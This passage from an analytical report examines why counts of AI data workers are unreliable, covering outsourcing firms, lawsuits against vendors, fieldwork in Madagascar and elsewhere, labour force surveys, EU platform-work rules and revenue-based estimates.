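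Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement covers everyone who worked as a contributor while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel refers to thousands of workers but gives no total. The number can't be worked out from the payment, which before legal fees would come to $2,500 each for 5,000 people or $250 each for 50,000. Any total would also count everyone who contributed over more than five years, in only one state.

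Dzieza reported in March 2026 that Mercor had faced three class actions within six months. Another followed in Texas on 8 May. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the allegation that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. That number is similar to those Mercor had already given journalists, so it may not be independent evidence.

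The case may never produce a better count. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is a private process in which workers usually have to bring their claims one at a time. If the judge agrees, Mercor may not have to tell a court how many people it has paid.

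## How do outsourcing firms and subcontracted teams fulfil client contracts?

Outsourcing firms assemble a team for each client contract and often disband it when the contract ends. Counts of registered users can miss these workers altogether. The firms' own headcounts can greatly overstate the number of data workers, because they usually include staff who answer phones or enter data for other clients.

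### From winning a contract to losing it

Firms such as Sama, CloudFactory and iMerit compete for contracts with companies that often buy from several suppliers at once. They can find clients through the online marketplaces of cloud computing companies. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for SOMO, Silva reports that Amazon recommends iMerit, Cogito and Quadrant to its cloud customers. Amazon screens these firms for cybersecurity and technical controls, and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon looks at working conditions.

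After winning a contract, a firm can hire new people or reassign its own workers. Sama's training records made reassignment easier. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of its co-authors, Mophat Okinyi, joined Sama in 2019, labelled data for ChatGPT, and later supervised other workers as a quality analyst.

The team then has to learn the client's instructions, which can be very detailed. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, Joan Kinyua, who started labelling data in 2017 and now leads the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, says that workers used to draw boxes around people, trees and houses. Later they also had to record whether a person was a child or an adult, and whether a car's indicator was on, in every frame of a video. She says that work that once took two hours could take twenty. A firm that takes on the same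 number of videos under the new instructions may need ten times as many people.

Short contracts make it easier to shrink the team afterwards. Kauna Malgwi moderated Facebook content for Sama from 2019 to 2023, and Sonia Kgomo did so from 2021 to 2023. Both lost their jobs when the project moved to a competitor, Majorel, shortly before their three-month contracts were due to expire. If all of Malgwi's contracts were that short, she would have signed about sixteen in four years, and a count of contracts would include her about sixteen times.

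Losing a large client can force a firm to cut jobs across the company. In 2024, Google ended a contract with Appen that accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. According to Silva, Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 direct employees, but nobody outside the company knows how many of its contractors lost work. Google said the work would go to "new suppliers". If those suppliers hired more people, their hiring would have looked like market growth, even though the work had only moved between firms.

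A firm's headcount can depend heavily on the date of the count. Suppose a firm starts the year with 400 staff. In April, it wins a six-month contract that needs 300 people, so it reassigns 100 of its staff and hires 200 more. The client leaves at the end of September, and the firm lets the 200 go. Its headcount is 400 in January, 600 in July and 400 in December. Over the year, it has employed 600 people but only 500 full-time equivalents, because the 200 temporary workers stayed for half the year. If the client's next supplier hires the same 200 people in October, the two firms can truthfully report that they employed 600 and 200 people that year. These figures add up to 800, although only 600 different people did the work.

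### What firms count for their clients

These firms keep detailed records. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two annotation centres in India between June and August 2022. Both were in smaller cities and towns and employed young local graduates, which the industry calls impact sourcing. The centres tried to measure everything, including tasks, datasets, working time, quality and each worker's performance.

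Both centres counted work daily, and managers used the figures to organise the work and supervise annotators. But clients largely decided what was counted. The researchers argue that this gave clients authority over the work from a distance, and that the figures left out much of the judgment annotators needed to label difficult cases. For example, a centre might record how many images someone had finished but not how hard they were to label.

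Besides building datasets, the centres checked the output of AI systems and provided staff to correct mistakes while a system was running. Contracts for live correction are likely to last longer than contracts to build a dataset, which end when the dataset is finished, because the client needs people for as long as the system is in use.

A well-run outsourcing firm can therefore look up how many people work on each client's project. Outsiders lack this information because neither the firm nor the client has to publish it.

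### How recruitment differs between four countries

The claim that platform counts fall short comes from a study by Casilli and colleagues, which included fieldwork on outsourcing firms in only one of its four countries. They collected questionnaires and interviews between 2018 and 2023. They chose countries where people speak Spanish, Portuguese or French because most earlier research was done in English, and much of it on Mechanical Turk.

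| Country | How the researchers found workers | Questionnaires | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Microworkers and Clickworker | 283 | 19 |
| Brazil | Microworkers and online groups for data workers | 477 | 15 |
| Madagascar | Ten companies that sell data work | 296 | 147, including managers |
| France | FouleFactory, a Paris-based platform later called Yappers | 909 | 90, including managers and clients |

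In Venezuela, people signed up individually to international platforms that paid in hard currency. This work was the main source of income for three-quarters of those surveyed, and many did it full-time. Brazilians used the same kind of platform, but only about a third relied on it for all their income. The French platform accepted only residents of France, for tasks that required knowledge of French language and culture. More than two-thirds of its workers used it to supplement other income.

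Few people in Madagascar use platforms like Microworkers, because many don't have a good enough internet connection to work from home. Instead, small local companies provide the computers and the connection, and hire people to carry out large contracts for French technology start-ups. Some of these companies are formal businesses and others are partly or wholly informal. Many already sold telephone support, remote sales or data entry to French clients before they added data work.

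Nine out of ten of these employees were under 35, and three-quarters had a higher education degree. Most had better wages and social protection than workers in the informal sector, but about half of their pay was a performance bonus. The French clients kept such close control that few management jobs were left for local people. Employees often moved sideways instead, for example from annotation to content moderation. Such a move would leave a firm's headcount unchanged but reduce the number of people labelling data by one.

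Contracts also varied within the same company. Casilli told WageIndicator that his team had met people with contracts for a month, five days or a single day, and others paid by the task. A firm that hires this way could report very different headcounts within the same week.

The fieldwork can't show how common data work is outside public platforms. The researchers collected 1,669 of the study's 1,965 questionnaires, or 85 per cent, through platforms. They sought out employees of outsourcing firms in Madagascar but recruited through platforms in the other three countries, so anyone who worked only for a firm in São Paulo or Caracas had little chance of taking part.

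The claim about undercounting is also most likely to be true in Madagascar, because few people register there and so there are few unused profiles for people employed only by local firms to outnumber. If Madagascar had 2,000 profiles and a fifth of their owners were working, those 400 people plus 1,600 employed only by local firms would equal the number of profiles. In France, about 210,000 people employed only by local firms would be needed.

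### The house in Antananarivo

In the best-known Malagasy example, a team of 120 people watched footage from surveillance cameras in European supermarkets day and night. Casilli told WageIndicator that they worked in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, from a shared house turned into a "data factory". The company that sells the cameras calls them "smart", and they supposedly detect people and interpret their behaviour automatically. The workers were young and well educated, and they knew that they were standing in for an AI system.

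They earned the equivalent of about €100 a month. Some received part of their pay in food, such as a kilogram of sugar, a kilogram of beans or five kilograms of rice, depending on their performance. The whole team's cash wages would total €12,000 a month. If each person worked 160 hours a month, €100 would come to about 63 cents an hour.

Casilli said that there was "no actual annotation" in this work, although people often describe it as labelling images. The workers looked at the footage and did the task that customers thought the software was doing. This counts as data work if the term includes keeping an AI system running, but a definition limited to preparing examples for software to learn from would exclude all 120 people.

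Nothing in Casilli's account suggests that the workers needed a profile on a public platform to get this job, and he doesn't say whether any had one for other work. Someone could have opened a Microworkers account, found their home connection too slow and joined the team in the house. Microworkers would then have an inactive account for a person doing data work full-time.

A team like this also supplies far more labour than the same number of platform users. If all 120 worked 40 hours a week, they would provide 4,800 hours. The platform workers DiPLab surveyed in Egypt averaged 12.3 hours a week, so it would take about 390 of them to provide the same hours. Claartje ter Hoeven's team at Utrecht University interviewed more than 5,000 platform workers in the European Union and found that most had tried data work for a while and then left.

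The Antananarivo team may not have been the only one working on these cameras. When Casilli described the project, Kinyua said she was certain she had worked on it too. She had labelled videos of people taking goods from supermarket shelves and either putting them in a cart or returning them. Other companies were developing similar systems, so she may have worked for a different client. But if she is right, the client used workers in at least two countries, and a visitor to the house would have seen only part of the workforce.

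### One worker, several firms

There may be several companies between a client and a worker. Casilli gave WageIndicator the example of an American company that hires a Chinese platform to recruit data workers. The Chinese platform passes the contract to a Japanese one, which passes it to a Spanish one. The Spanish platform recruits people in France, who produce the data and send it back to the United States. He didn't name the companies or say how many people were involved.

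If 100 people in France do the work, their effect on a count depends on where they register and whom each platform includes in its total.

| Situation | Chinese platform's count | Japanese platform's count | Spanish platform's count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone registers with all three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Everyone registers with the Spanish platform, and each platform counts only its own users | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
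| Everyone registers with the Spanish platform, and the other two include their partners' workers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Ten people register with the Spanish platform and hire the other 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The Spanish platform hires a French firm, whose staff have no accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third situations produce the same total, but the usual correction for multi-homing works only in the first. In the third, the workers have registered only once and may never have heard of the Chinese and Japanese platforms. If researchers ask how many platforms they use, they answer "one", so the total stays at 300.

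The last two situations produce the opposite error. Researchers who survey registered users might reach the ten team leaders and learn from them that other people share the work. If the French firm has no users to survey, they would first have to discover that the firm exists.

A chain like this can also make workers appear to be in the wrong country. The American company's accounts would show payments to a Chinese supplier, although nobody in China labelled anything. Casilli and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Africa, where work from Madagascar, Cameroon, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire reaches European clients through Morocco and Tunisia, where many of the companies that handle administration and management for those clients are based.

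### Who supplies the largest technology companies?

The most useful public list of suppliers comes from SOMO. Silva searched news reports, trade union statements and companies' own publications for firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. She found at least 30 different firms, including 18 that supply Amazon, 15 that supply Google and 15 that supply Microsoft.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 48 supplier relationships between them, but the list has only 30 suppliers, so at least 18 of those relationships must be with suppliers already counted for another of the three, even before adding Meta and Nvidia. If each client published the combined workforce of its suppliers, adding up those figures would count many people two or three times.

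Silva acknowledges that her list of 30 companies is probably far from complete, and notes that the business database Crunchbase has almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Her 30 are equal to about 6 per cent of that number, although they may do a much larger share of the work because their clients are so big. A search of public sources is also more likely to find suppliers that advertise, or whose workers have gone on strike or spoken to journalists. The small companies in Madagascar would be hard to find this way.

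Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the work happens in poorer countries. Silva describes suppliers such as Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital as outsourcing firms, and others such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI as platforms for online workers. Other researchers count Appen as a platform, so adding a total for outsourcing firms to a total for platforms could easily count Appen's million contractors twice.

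Silva's work shows that large clients buy from many firms. No single supplier can therefore say how many people do data work for Amazon, and Amazon may not know either if its suppliers subcontract.

### What confidentiality clauses hide

In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used to develop their AI models. Scale AI would not confirm to Silva that it worked for Amazon. Wangari and Vaidyanathan report in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* that contracts with technology companies often limit what outsourcing firms can say.

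The workers also sign confidentiality agreements, so they may not be able to name the client or, sometimes, even describe the job. Members of the African Content Moderators Union told Pidoux and colleagues that some firms officially call their moderators and data labellers "customer service representatives". Different departments in the same building may handle customer calls, content moderation and labelling. Such a firm could report thousands of employees but no data labellers.

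Secrecy also affects who answers surveys. Pidoux and her co-authors received 81 responses to a questionnaire, mostly from former employees, because people who still had contracts feared reprisals. Almost all the respondents were in Kenya, and 71 per cent had worked at Sama. Only three worked exclusively as data labellers, and the researchers left them out of the analysis to concentrate on moderators. The survey is useful evidence of working conditions, such as the 61 per cent who worked more than eight hours a day, but it is little help in estimating how many people label data.

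The researchers also tried using European data protection law, which lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. Sama and Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that has since absorbed Majorel, at first argued that the law did not protect workers in Kenya. Two former employees eventually obtained their offer letters, contracts and contract extensions. These documents can prove that a particular person worked for a firm and for how long, but each worker can request only their own records, so measuring a team of 500 this way would require all 500 to apply.

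### How one firm appeared to have three million employees

Pidoux and colleagues mapped content moderation and data labelling across Africa. They started with the union members' knowledge, because firms often change their names or operate under several, and then checked company websites. An earlier version of the map, *DATA4MODS*, showed 78 outsourcing centres in 39 African countries. The later paper identifies 17 firms and raises the number of countries to 43.

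Its figure for Teleperformance Nigeria is not the only one that is clearly wrong as a count of data workers.

| Firm | Employees listed | What the figure probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| Africashore | 3,047,956 | Members of a professional network |
| Teleperformance Nigeria | 410,000 | Teleperformance's staff worldwide |
| Majorel Kenya | 82,000 | Possibly Majorel's staff worldwide |
| Sigma AI | 25,000 | Remote workers in Africa and elsewhere |
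| Hugo | 3,800 | The whole firm |
| StepWise | 1,001–5,000 | The whole firm |
| Four smaller firms | 212–400 | The whole of each firm |

The total is about 3.57 million people, 85 per cent of them at Africashore. If they all worked at the 78 centres on the earlier map, the average centre would have about 46,000 people.

Africashore describes itself in Populer's *AfricaShore* as an outsourcing platform for IT and other services with "a network of 4 million professionals", including more than 360,000 freelance IT consultants. The figure of 3,047,956 was probably an earlier count of this network, mistaken for a count of employees. Joining the network may involve little more than sending in a CV. In an advertisement on the job site Emploi.ci, Africashore asked software engineers for CVs to pass on to clients for "future recruitment campaigns". The three million people counted are therefore much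 more like registered users of a freelancing website than an outsourcing firm's staff, and most of them probably have nothing to do with data labelling.

The figure for Teleperformance's Nigerian branch seems to be the company's worldwide total. The World Economic Forum's *Teleperformance* gives that total as 410,000 employees in more than 170 markets. Even the correct figure for Nigeria would include people who answer customers' questions for banks or phone companies. The number for Majorel Kenya looks like the same kind of error. Since Majorel is now part of Teleperformance, the list may also count some people twice, depending on when each figure dates from.

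Without the four largest figures, the total falls from 3.57 million to between 5,000 and 9,200. This is still not a good estimate of Africa's data workers, because it includes people who do other work, such as the staff of Realm Digital, which provides services to a bank, a phone company and a supermarket chain. It also leaves out Sigma AI's African workers and everyone at the seven firms for which the researchers found no staff numbers. One of those firms is Sama, where most of the questionnaire's respondents had worked.

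Pidoux and her co-authors warn that the sizes are the companies' own estimates and that the number of remote workers is unclear, but they also conclude from these figures that very large multinationals dominate the industry. That may be true, since Teleperformance is enormous, but its size doesn't show how much data work it does. Much of the industry's apparent spread across the continent on the map could also come from one company, Africashore, which operates in 36 countries but mainly supplies IT staff.

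## What do official statistics and reporting laws capture?

Official labour statistics count many data workers as employed, but rarely show that they do data work. A doctor who grades chatbot answers in the evenings appears as a doctor, and someone who labels images for an outsourcing firm may appear as an office clerk. Newer surveys also ask about work found through apps and websites. They pick up more data workers, but usually group them with people who do other kinds of work.

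### How a labour force survey classifies a person

Governments estimate employment mainly by interviewing a sample of households. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the Current Population Survey for this. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) includes a version of the survey's basic questions. The interviewer asks whether each adult did any work for pay last week. If someone had several jobs, the main job is the one they usually work the most hours at. The interviewer then asks for the employer's name, the kind of business, and the person's occupation and usual duties.

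Statisticians turn these answers into codes. European countries use the NACE classification for industries and ISCO-08 for occupations, according to Eurostat (2024), the EU's statistical office. The industry code describes the employer's business, whatever the employee does there, so a hospital cook gets the code for health care.

A survey that asks about a single week misses many people who do data work only occasionally. For example, a shop assistant in the United States might work 35 hours a week and also label images on Microworkers for three hours in one week of each month. Her main job is in retail, and she may mention the labelling as a second job only if the interview covers the week when she did it. If 100 people each label images in one random week out of four, the survey can find only about 25 of them.

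An hour of paid work in a week is enough for a person to count as employed. A student with no other job who labels images one week in four would therefore count as employed only in that week. A shop assistant who labels images on the same schedule would count as employed in all four weeks because of the shop job.

A doctor works 40 hours a week at a hospital and six for Mercor, checking medical answers. An employment survey classifies her by her main job, as a physician in the hospital industry. If the interviewer asks about her second job, she may name Mercor as the company but still give her occupation as "doctor", since the answers she checks are medical. She counts as one employed person with or without the second job, so even a large increase in this kind of evening work would not raise total employment.

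The third person labels images full-time for an outsourcing firm. Because this is her main job, the survey is likely to record it whichever week it covers. But if she says that her employer provides customer support and that she enters data, she will get the same codes as thousands of people who have nothing to do with AI. Some African firms officially call their labellers customer service representatives, which would make them even harder to identify.

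These surveys also count people where they live. An annotator in Nairobi whose client is an American AI company belongs in Kenya's employment figures and would not appear in American household data.

### Is there an occupation code for data annotators?

Neither ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, nor the American classification has a separate category for data annotators, so statisticians have to choose the nearest match, such as data entry clerk. A new code would help to identify people who annotate data for an outsourcing firm as their main job, but not doctors or shop assistants who do it as a second job, unless statisticians also published figures on second jobs.

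China is the main exception. In 2020, its government recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation, and the official standard for it includes data annotators. The standard also includes people who test algorithms, so a count of AI trainers would include some people who don't label data. China has also designated seven cities as bases for the data-labelling industry. Counts from these bases could cover annotators more directly, but they would miss annotators elsewhere in the country.

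### What statisticians mean by platform work

Several statistical offices have tried to measure work that people get through websites and apps, whatever their main job is. The OECD's *Handbook on Measuring Digital Platform Employment and Work*, produced in 2023 with the International Labour Organization (ILO) and Eurostat, calls this "digital platform employment". It counts people who work for pay or profit through or on a digital platform for at least one hour in the period the survey covers. The platform must also control or organise essential parts of the work, such as access to clients, payment or the distribution of tasks.

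The handbook describes a platform as an intermediary between a worker and a customer, owned by a separate third party. Mechanical Turk fitted this description well, and the handbook lists it as an example, along with Clickworker. The definition doesn't mention managed vendors or outsourcing firms, so readers have to infer how it applies to them.

| Worker | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who picks tasks on an open marketplace | Yes | The site connects workers with clients and handles payment |
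| A self-employed labeller on a vendor's own website | Probably | The vendor distributes, checks and pays for the tasks, but sells the finished data itself |
| A professional hired for one project, such as Katya | Probably | The vendor organises the work online, but she never deals with the client |
| A salaried annotator at an outsourcing firm | No | The employer is an ordinary company, even if its staff use software to label data |
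| A member of a local team using somebody else's account | Unclear | The work takes place on a platform, but the worker has no agreement with it |

The second and third rows are debatable. The handbook supports including these workers, because it says that self-employed people may provide their services to the platform itself rather than to its customers. But Polivka, in *The What and How of Measuring Digital Platform Work*, expects most definitions to leave out transactions between businesses and the workers associated with them. A vendor and the carmaker that buys its labelled photographs are both businesses, so a statistician who applied this exclusion strictly could leave out the vendor's contractors too.

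Annotators employed in an outsourcing firm's office usually fall more clearly outside platform work, because they have ordinary jobs done on a computer. Polivka, who works at BLS, excludes work that merely uses a company's internal software, such as a program that assigns customers to staff. The handbook includes employees only if their employer owns the platform on which they work.

Polivka sets out nine questions that anyone defining platform work has to answer. Several concern the platform's control over matching, prices and workers' behaviour. Others concern how often someone works, what share of their earnings comes from platforms and how far back the survey looks. The broadest definition includes anyone who has ever signed up, as a count of registered profiles does, while the narrowest includes only people who work regularly and have done so in the past week.

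The way a survey counts platform workers can greatly change the result. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* estimates that 1.6 per cent of American adults did platform work as their primary job in the past week, while 4.4 per cent did some in the past six months. The second figure is higher because it covers a longer period and includes people with another main job. Both differences matter for data work, because much of it is occasional or done on the side.

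### The American surveys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first asked about platform work in May 2017, in an occasional set of extra questions called the Contingent Worker Supplement. Four new questions covered short jobs that people found through a website or app that also arranged payment. The BLS's *Electronically mediated work* reports that these questions did not work as intended because many people incorrectly answered "yes". Staff had to correct the data by hand, using respondents' written answers. The corrected estimate was 1.6 million workers, or about 1 per cent of total employment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Over a million Americans rely for income on gig work* (2018).

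That number includes drivers and couriers as well as people who work online, so it is far too broad to be an estimate of data workers. It also excludes anyone who did no platform work in the week of the survey.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded the questions in July 2023 and asked them about second jobs too, but left the results out of its main publication. In 2024, it said it planned to release them "soon".

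The questions proposed for July 2026 are much better suited to data work. They would cover four weeks instead of one, include people who have no job at the time of the interview, and ask about the type of work and the days and hours people spend on it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*.

Kaplan and her co-authors tested a draft in late 2025, in 17 interviews and an online survey of 472 people. The draft asked whether respondents had used "an app or website to get any of the paid work" they did the previous week, and then about the previous four weeks. In the online survey, 213 people had done such work in the past week, and the longer period added 34 more, an increase of 16 per cent. Of those who said how many weeks they had done such work, two-thirds had done it in all four, so the longer period made less difference than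 it would for people who work only occasionally.

One of the draft's 12 types of work was "Data entry/annotation, training/testing for AI". It was the most common answer, chosen by about 67 of the 248 people who saw the question (27 per cent). This share is a very poor guide to the American workforce, because the researchers recruited from a panel of people who take online surveys for money, and deliberately sought out gig workers and freelancers. But the answers do show that people who train AI can recognise their work in the list.

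The category doesn't isolate data work for AI, since it includes people who type invoices into spreadsheets as well as people who grade chatbot answers. It could also miss people who do data work on the side. The draft questions covered only the app or website that had provided most of a person's work, and interviewers had to choose one type of work for it. An Uber driver who labels images between trips would appear only as a driver.

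The introduction to the questions could also lead people to leave out work. Its examples were transport, food delivery, home health care, tutoring and writing computer code. One interviewee said of the list, "that's all you see". A doctor with a contract from Mercor might not think of her evening work as work she got through an app. BLS's researchers added a reminder to include work that wasn't among the examples, but the reminder only helps if people see grading chatbots as similar to delivering food.

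If the final questions resemble the draft, they could produce an estimate of hours as well as people. Someone who did annotation in two of the past four weeks, for three days a week and four hours a day, would have worked 24 hours, or 0.15 of a full-time job of 160 hours. Adding up these answers, weighted to represent the whole population, would give a number of full-time equivalents. However, about half of the people asked for their daily hours in the online test said their hours varied, and the follow-up question only established whether they typically worked four hours or more.

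Tax records provide another official count. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023* finds that about 5.6 million Americans had tax forms reporting income from platform companies by 2023, three times as many as in 2019. These records don't depend on people remembering a few hours of work or understanding a survey question, but they don't show whether someone was paid for driving or for labelling images.

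### The European surveys

Early European surveys often used the term "digital platform", which people didn't understand. Britain's statistical office, for example, asked, "have you used a digital platform to find work", and then briefly described the kind of work it meant. Later surveys generally list activities or describe how the work is organised.

In 2022, 16 EU countries and Norway tested a common set of questions in their labour force surveys. According to Polivka, the questions covered 15 activities, including "online support or checks for online content" and "data or text entry". Both could include data work, though neither mentions AI.

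Eurostat's *Employment statistics* (2023) reports that 3 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 had worked through a platform for at least an hour in the past 12 months. Delivery was the most common activity, at 1 per cent of this age group, followed by selling goods at 0.7 per cent. Online support and the category for other tasks each accounted for 0.2 per cent. Even if everyone in those two categories had been a data worker, they would have made up only about 0.4 per cent of the age group. Some data workers may instead have chosen the IT or translation categories, at 0.1 per cent each.

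Most of the people counted had done very little platform work recently. Only 21.5 per cent of them had also worked through a platform in the past month, and of those, 22.7 per cent had worked more than 30 hours. For every 10,000 people of working age, the results were therefore approximately:

- 300 who had worked at least an hour in the past year
- 65 who had also worked in the past month
- 15 who had worked more than 30 hours in that month

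The last figure in this list is 95 per cent lower than the first, even though all three come from the same survey.

The results also conflict with the EU's best-known figure. The Council of the EU's *Five key questions about platform workers in the EU* puts the number of platform workers at 28.3 million in 2022, almost as many as worked in manufacturing. For that to be 3 per cent of the working-age population, the EU would need about 943 million working-age people, more than twice its total population. The survey left out several large countries, including Germany and Spain, but that alone can't explain the gap. Even if the whole EU had the unusually high share that the National Statistics Office Malta found in Malta, almost 5 per cent, the total would be far below 28.3 million.

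The true share could be lower than 3 per cent, because three countries found that 10 to 20 per cent of their positive answers were wrong. Eurostat says this happened particularly with IT-related tasks, where respondents can easily confuse working online with finding work through a platform. Six countries tried to check answers against lists of platforms, but most struggled to keep the lists up to date as companies appeared, closed or changed their names. Data vendors that recruit under a second name would cause the same problem.

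The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2887* (2024) sets common questions for all EU countries for 2026. It has nine codes for types of platform work, but none for data work. A data annotator would fall under "Other digital platform work", perhaps together with a translator and a tutor, or under "IT services". Only a person's main type of platform work receives a code, so somebody who does some data work but mostly delivers food would not be counted as a data worker.

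The 2026 questions improve on the earlier survey in other ways. They distinguish people who worked once from those who worked monthly or weekly, and record whether platform work was a person's main job, second job or an additional one. They also group average monthly hours into six bands, from less than one hour to 100 or more. Statistical offices could learn much more about data workers if they split up the "other" category using people's own descriptions, but the regulation doesn't require them to collect those descriptions.

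### Counting through the EU Platform Work Directive

Companies can provide some of this information more easily than household surveys can, because they know whom they paid, even if the workers wouldn't describe themselves as platform workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires platforms to report how many people work through them. Mondaq describes the directive's best-known provision, a presumption that people are employees when the platform controls and directs their work.

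Under Article 17, a platform must break this number down by people's level of activity and contractual status. It must also give the average weekly hours and income of those who work regularly, and name the intermediaries it contracts with. It must update the figures at least every six months, although countries may let smaller companies report once a year. These rules would produce three of the four measures of size that a registration total leaves out: people at work, their hours and their pay.

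The directive applies to platforms that organise work performed in the EU, wherever the company is based. An American vendor with contractors in France can therefore come under it. But a German platform doesn't have to report its workers in Venezuela, because they work outside the EU. Most of the Kenyan, Malagasy and Venezuelan workers described in earlier sections would remain uncounted.

Managed vendors may dispute whether the directive covers them. It defines a digital labour platform as a service that organises paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A vendor could argue that it sells data rather than the organisation of work. That argument looks weak for a company whose software assigns tasks and tracks how long each one takes, but it is stronger for an outsourcing firm with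 salaried staff and human supervisors.

The directive also covers workers whose contract is with an intermediary rather than the platform, including when there is a chain of subcontractors. This could reveal some of the hired teams that surveys of registered users miss. But several platforms might report the same worker, either because the platforms share a contract or because she works for all of them, so the authorities would need to match individual workers before adding up the totals.

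EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so reports covering the whole EU are still to come. Even then, researchers may not be able to use them, because the figures go to national authorities and workers' representatives and the directive doesn't require anyone to publish them.

### The ILO's proposed convention

Outside the EU, any general duty to count platform workers would have to come from national law or a new international agreement. In June 2025, the ILO's annual conference decided to prepare a convention on platform work and a recommendation with more detailed guidance, and scheduled the final discussion for June 2026. ILO recommendations aren't binding, and conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. A convention normally comes into force a year after two countries ratify it, so one adopted in June 2026 could not oblige any government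 to collect figures before mid-2027.

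## Can spending measure the market better than headcounts?

Spending figures avoid some of the problems with headcounts. Clients pay nothing for idle profiles, and a person who works for three vendors adds only what each of them pays her. But to estimate the number of workers from spending, a researcher also needs to know what share of the money reaches them and how much they earn per hour, because a billion dollars can pay for 10,000 full-time jobs or 150,000 depending on both.

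### From dollars to full-time jobs

This formula converts a vendor's revenue into full-time equivalents:

full-time equivalents = R × s / (w × h)

Here R is the vendor's annual revenue, s is the share paid to workers, w is their average hourly pay and h is the number of hours in a full-time year. If R is $1 billion and s is 60 per cent, workers receive $600 million. If h is 2,000, a full-time job at $30 an hour costs $60,000 a year, so the money pays for 10,000 jobs. At $2 an hour, a job costs $4,000 a year and the money pays for 150,000.

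Both rates are realistic. Surge AI paid around $30 an hour, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), while Schmidt estimated that experienced image labellers earned $1 to $2 an hour.

Spending can therefore rise while the amount of work falls. If clients double their spending to $2 billion but switch from labellers at $2 an hour to professionals at $60, the number of full-time jobs drops from 150,000 to 10,000.

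The formula also gives a badly wrong answer if w is the wrong kind of average. Suppose half of the $600 million goes to experts at $100 an hour and half to labellers at $3. The experts supply 3 million hours and the labellers 100 million, the equivalent of 51,500 full-time jobs. Using the midpoint of the two rates, $51.50, would give about 5,800. The calculation has to treat each kind of work separately, but clients don't publish how they divide their spending.

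The easiest pay rates to find are those vendors advertise to scarce specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, citing Bloomberg. These rates don't show how many hours anyone worked at them. Mercor's Nova project, which thousands of people joined, paid $16 an hour.

### What the vendors earn

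Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That implies about $361 million for 2025. Gross revenue is everything that clients pay, before Mercor pays its contractors.

Companies often prefer to quote annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates in its profile *Mercor* that the figure reached $3 billion at the end of October. These figures show how fast Mercor is growing, but they overstate how much work it has already paid for. Doubling its actual revenue for the first half of the year gives only $1.2 billion.

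Handshake is growing even faster. Its annualised gross revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion later in the year, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. The Verge had put it at just over $150 million in November 2025. Revenue may have more than tripled in those two months, but The Verge doesn't specify whether its figure is gross, so the two may not be comparable.

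| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Before paying workers? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Yes | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year | Annualised, October 2026 | Yes | Sacra |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion a year | Annualised, 2026 | Yes | The Information |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion | 2024 | Not stated | *Feeding the machine* |
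| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Not stated | *Feeding the machine* |
| Scale AI | $2 billion (forecast) | 2025 | Not stated | *Feeding the machine* |
| Micro1 | $100 million a year | Annualised, July 2025 | Not stated | *Feeding the machine* |

A company's revenue understates client spending if it excludes the money passed on to contractors. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of Mercor's gross revenue. If a similar company reported only the part it kept, $1 billion of client spending would appear as $300 million to $400 million.

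Not all of the revenue in the table comes from data work. Scale told The Verge that its data business and its applications business each had "nine figures of revenue". If Scale meant annual revenue, the data business brought in less than $1 billion, or under half of the $2 billion forecast for the whole company.

Adding up vendors' revenues can also count the same dollar twice. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data. Suppose an AI developer pays Scale $10 million for such a project, Scale pays Mercor $6 million for the engineers, and Mercor pays them $4 million. The two vendors have combined revenue of $16 million, although the developer spent $10 million. If we assume that workers get 60 per cent of the combined revenue, we estimate their pay at $9.6 million, more than twice what they received, and longer subcontracting chains make the error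 worse.

One vendor's growth may also come from work that another has lost, as when Google moved its work away from Appen. In June 2025, Meta took a 49 per cent stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, and rival AI developers moved their work elsewhere. Handshake's chief executive said that demand tripled overnight.

### Testing the formula on Mercor

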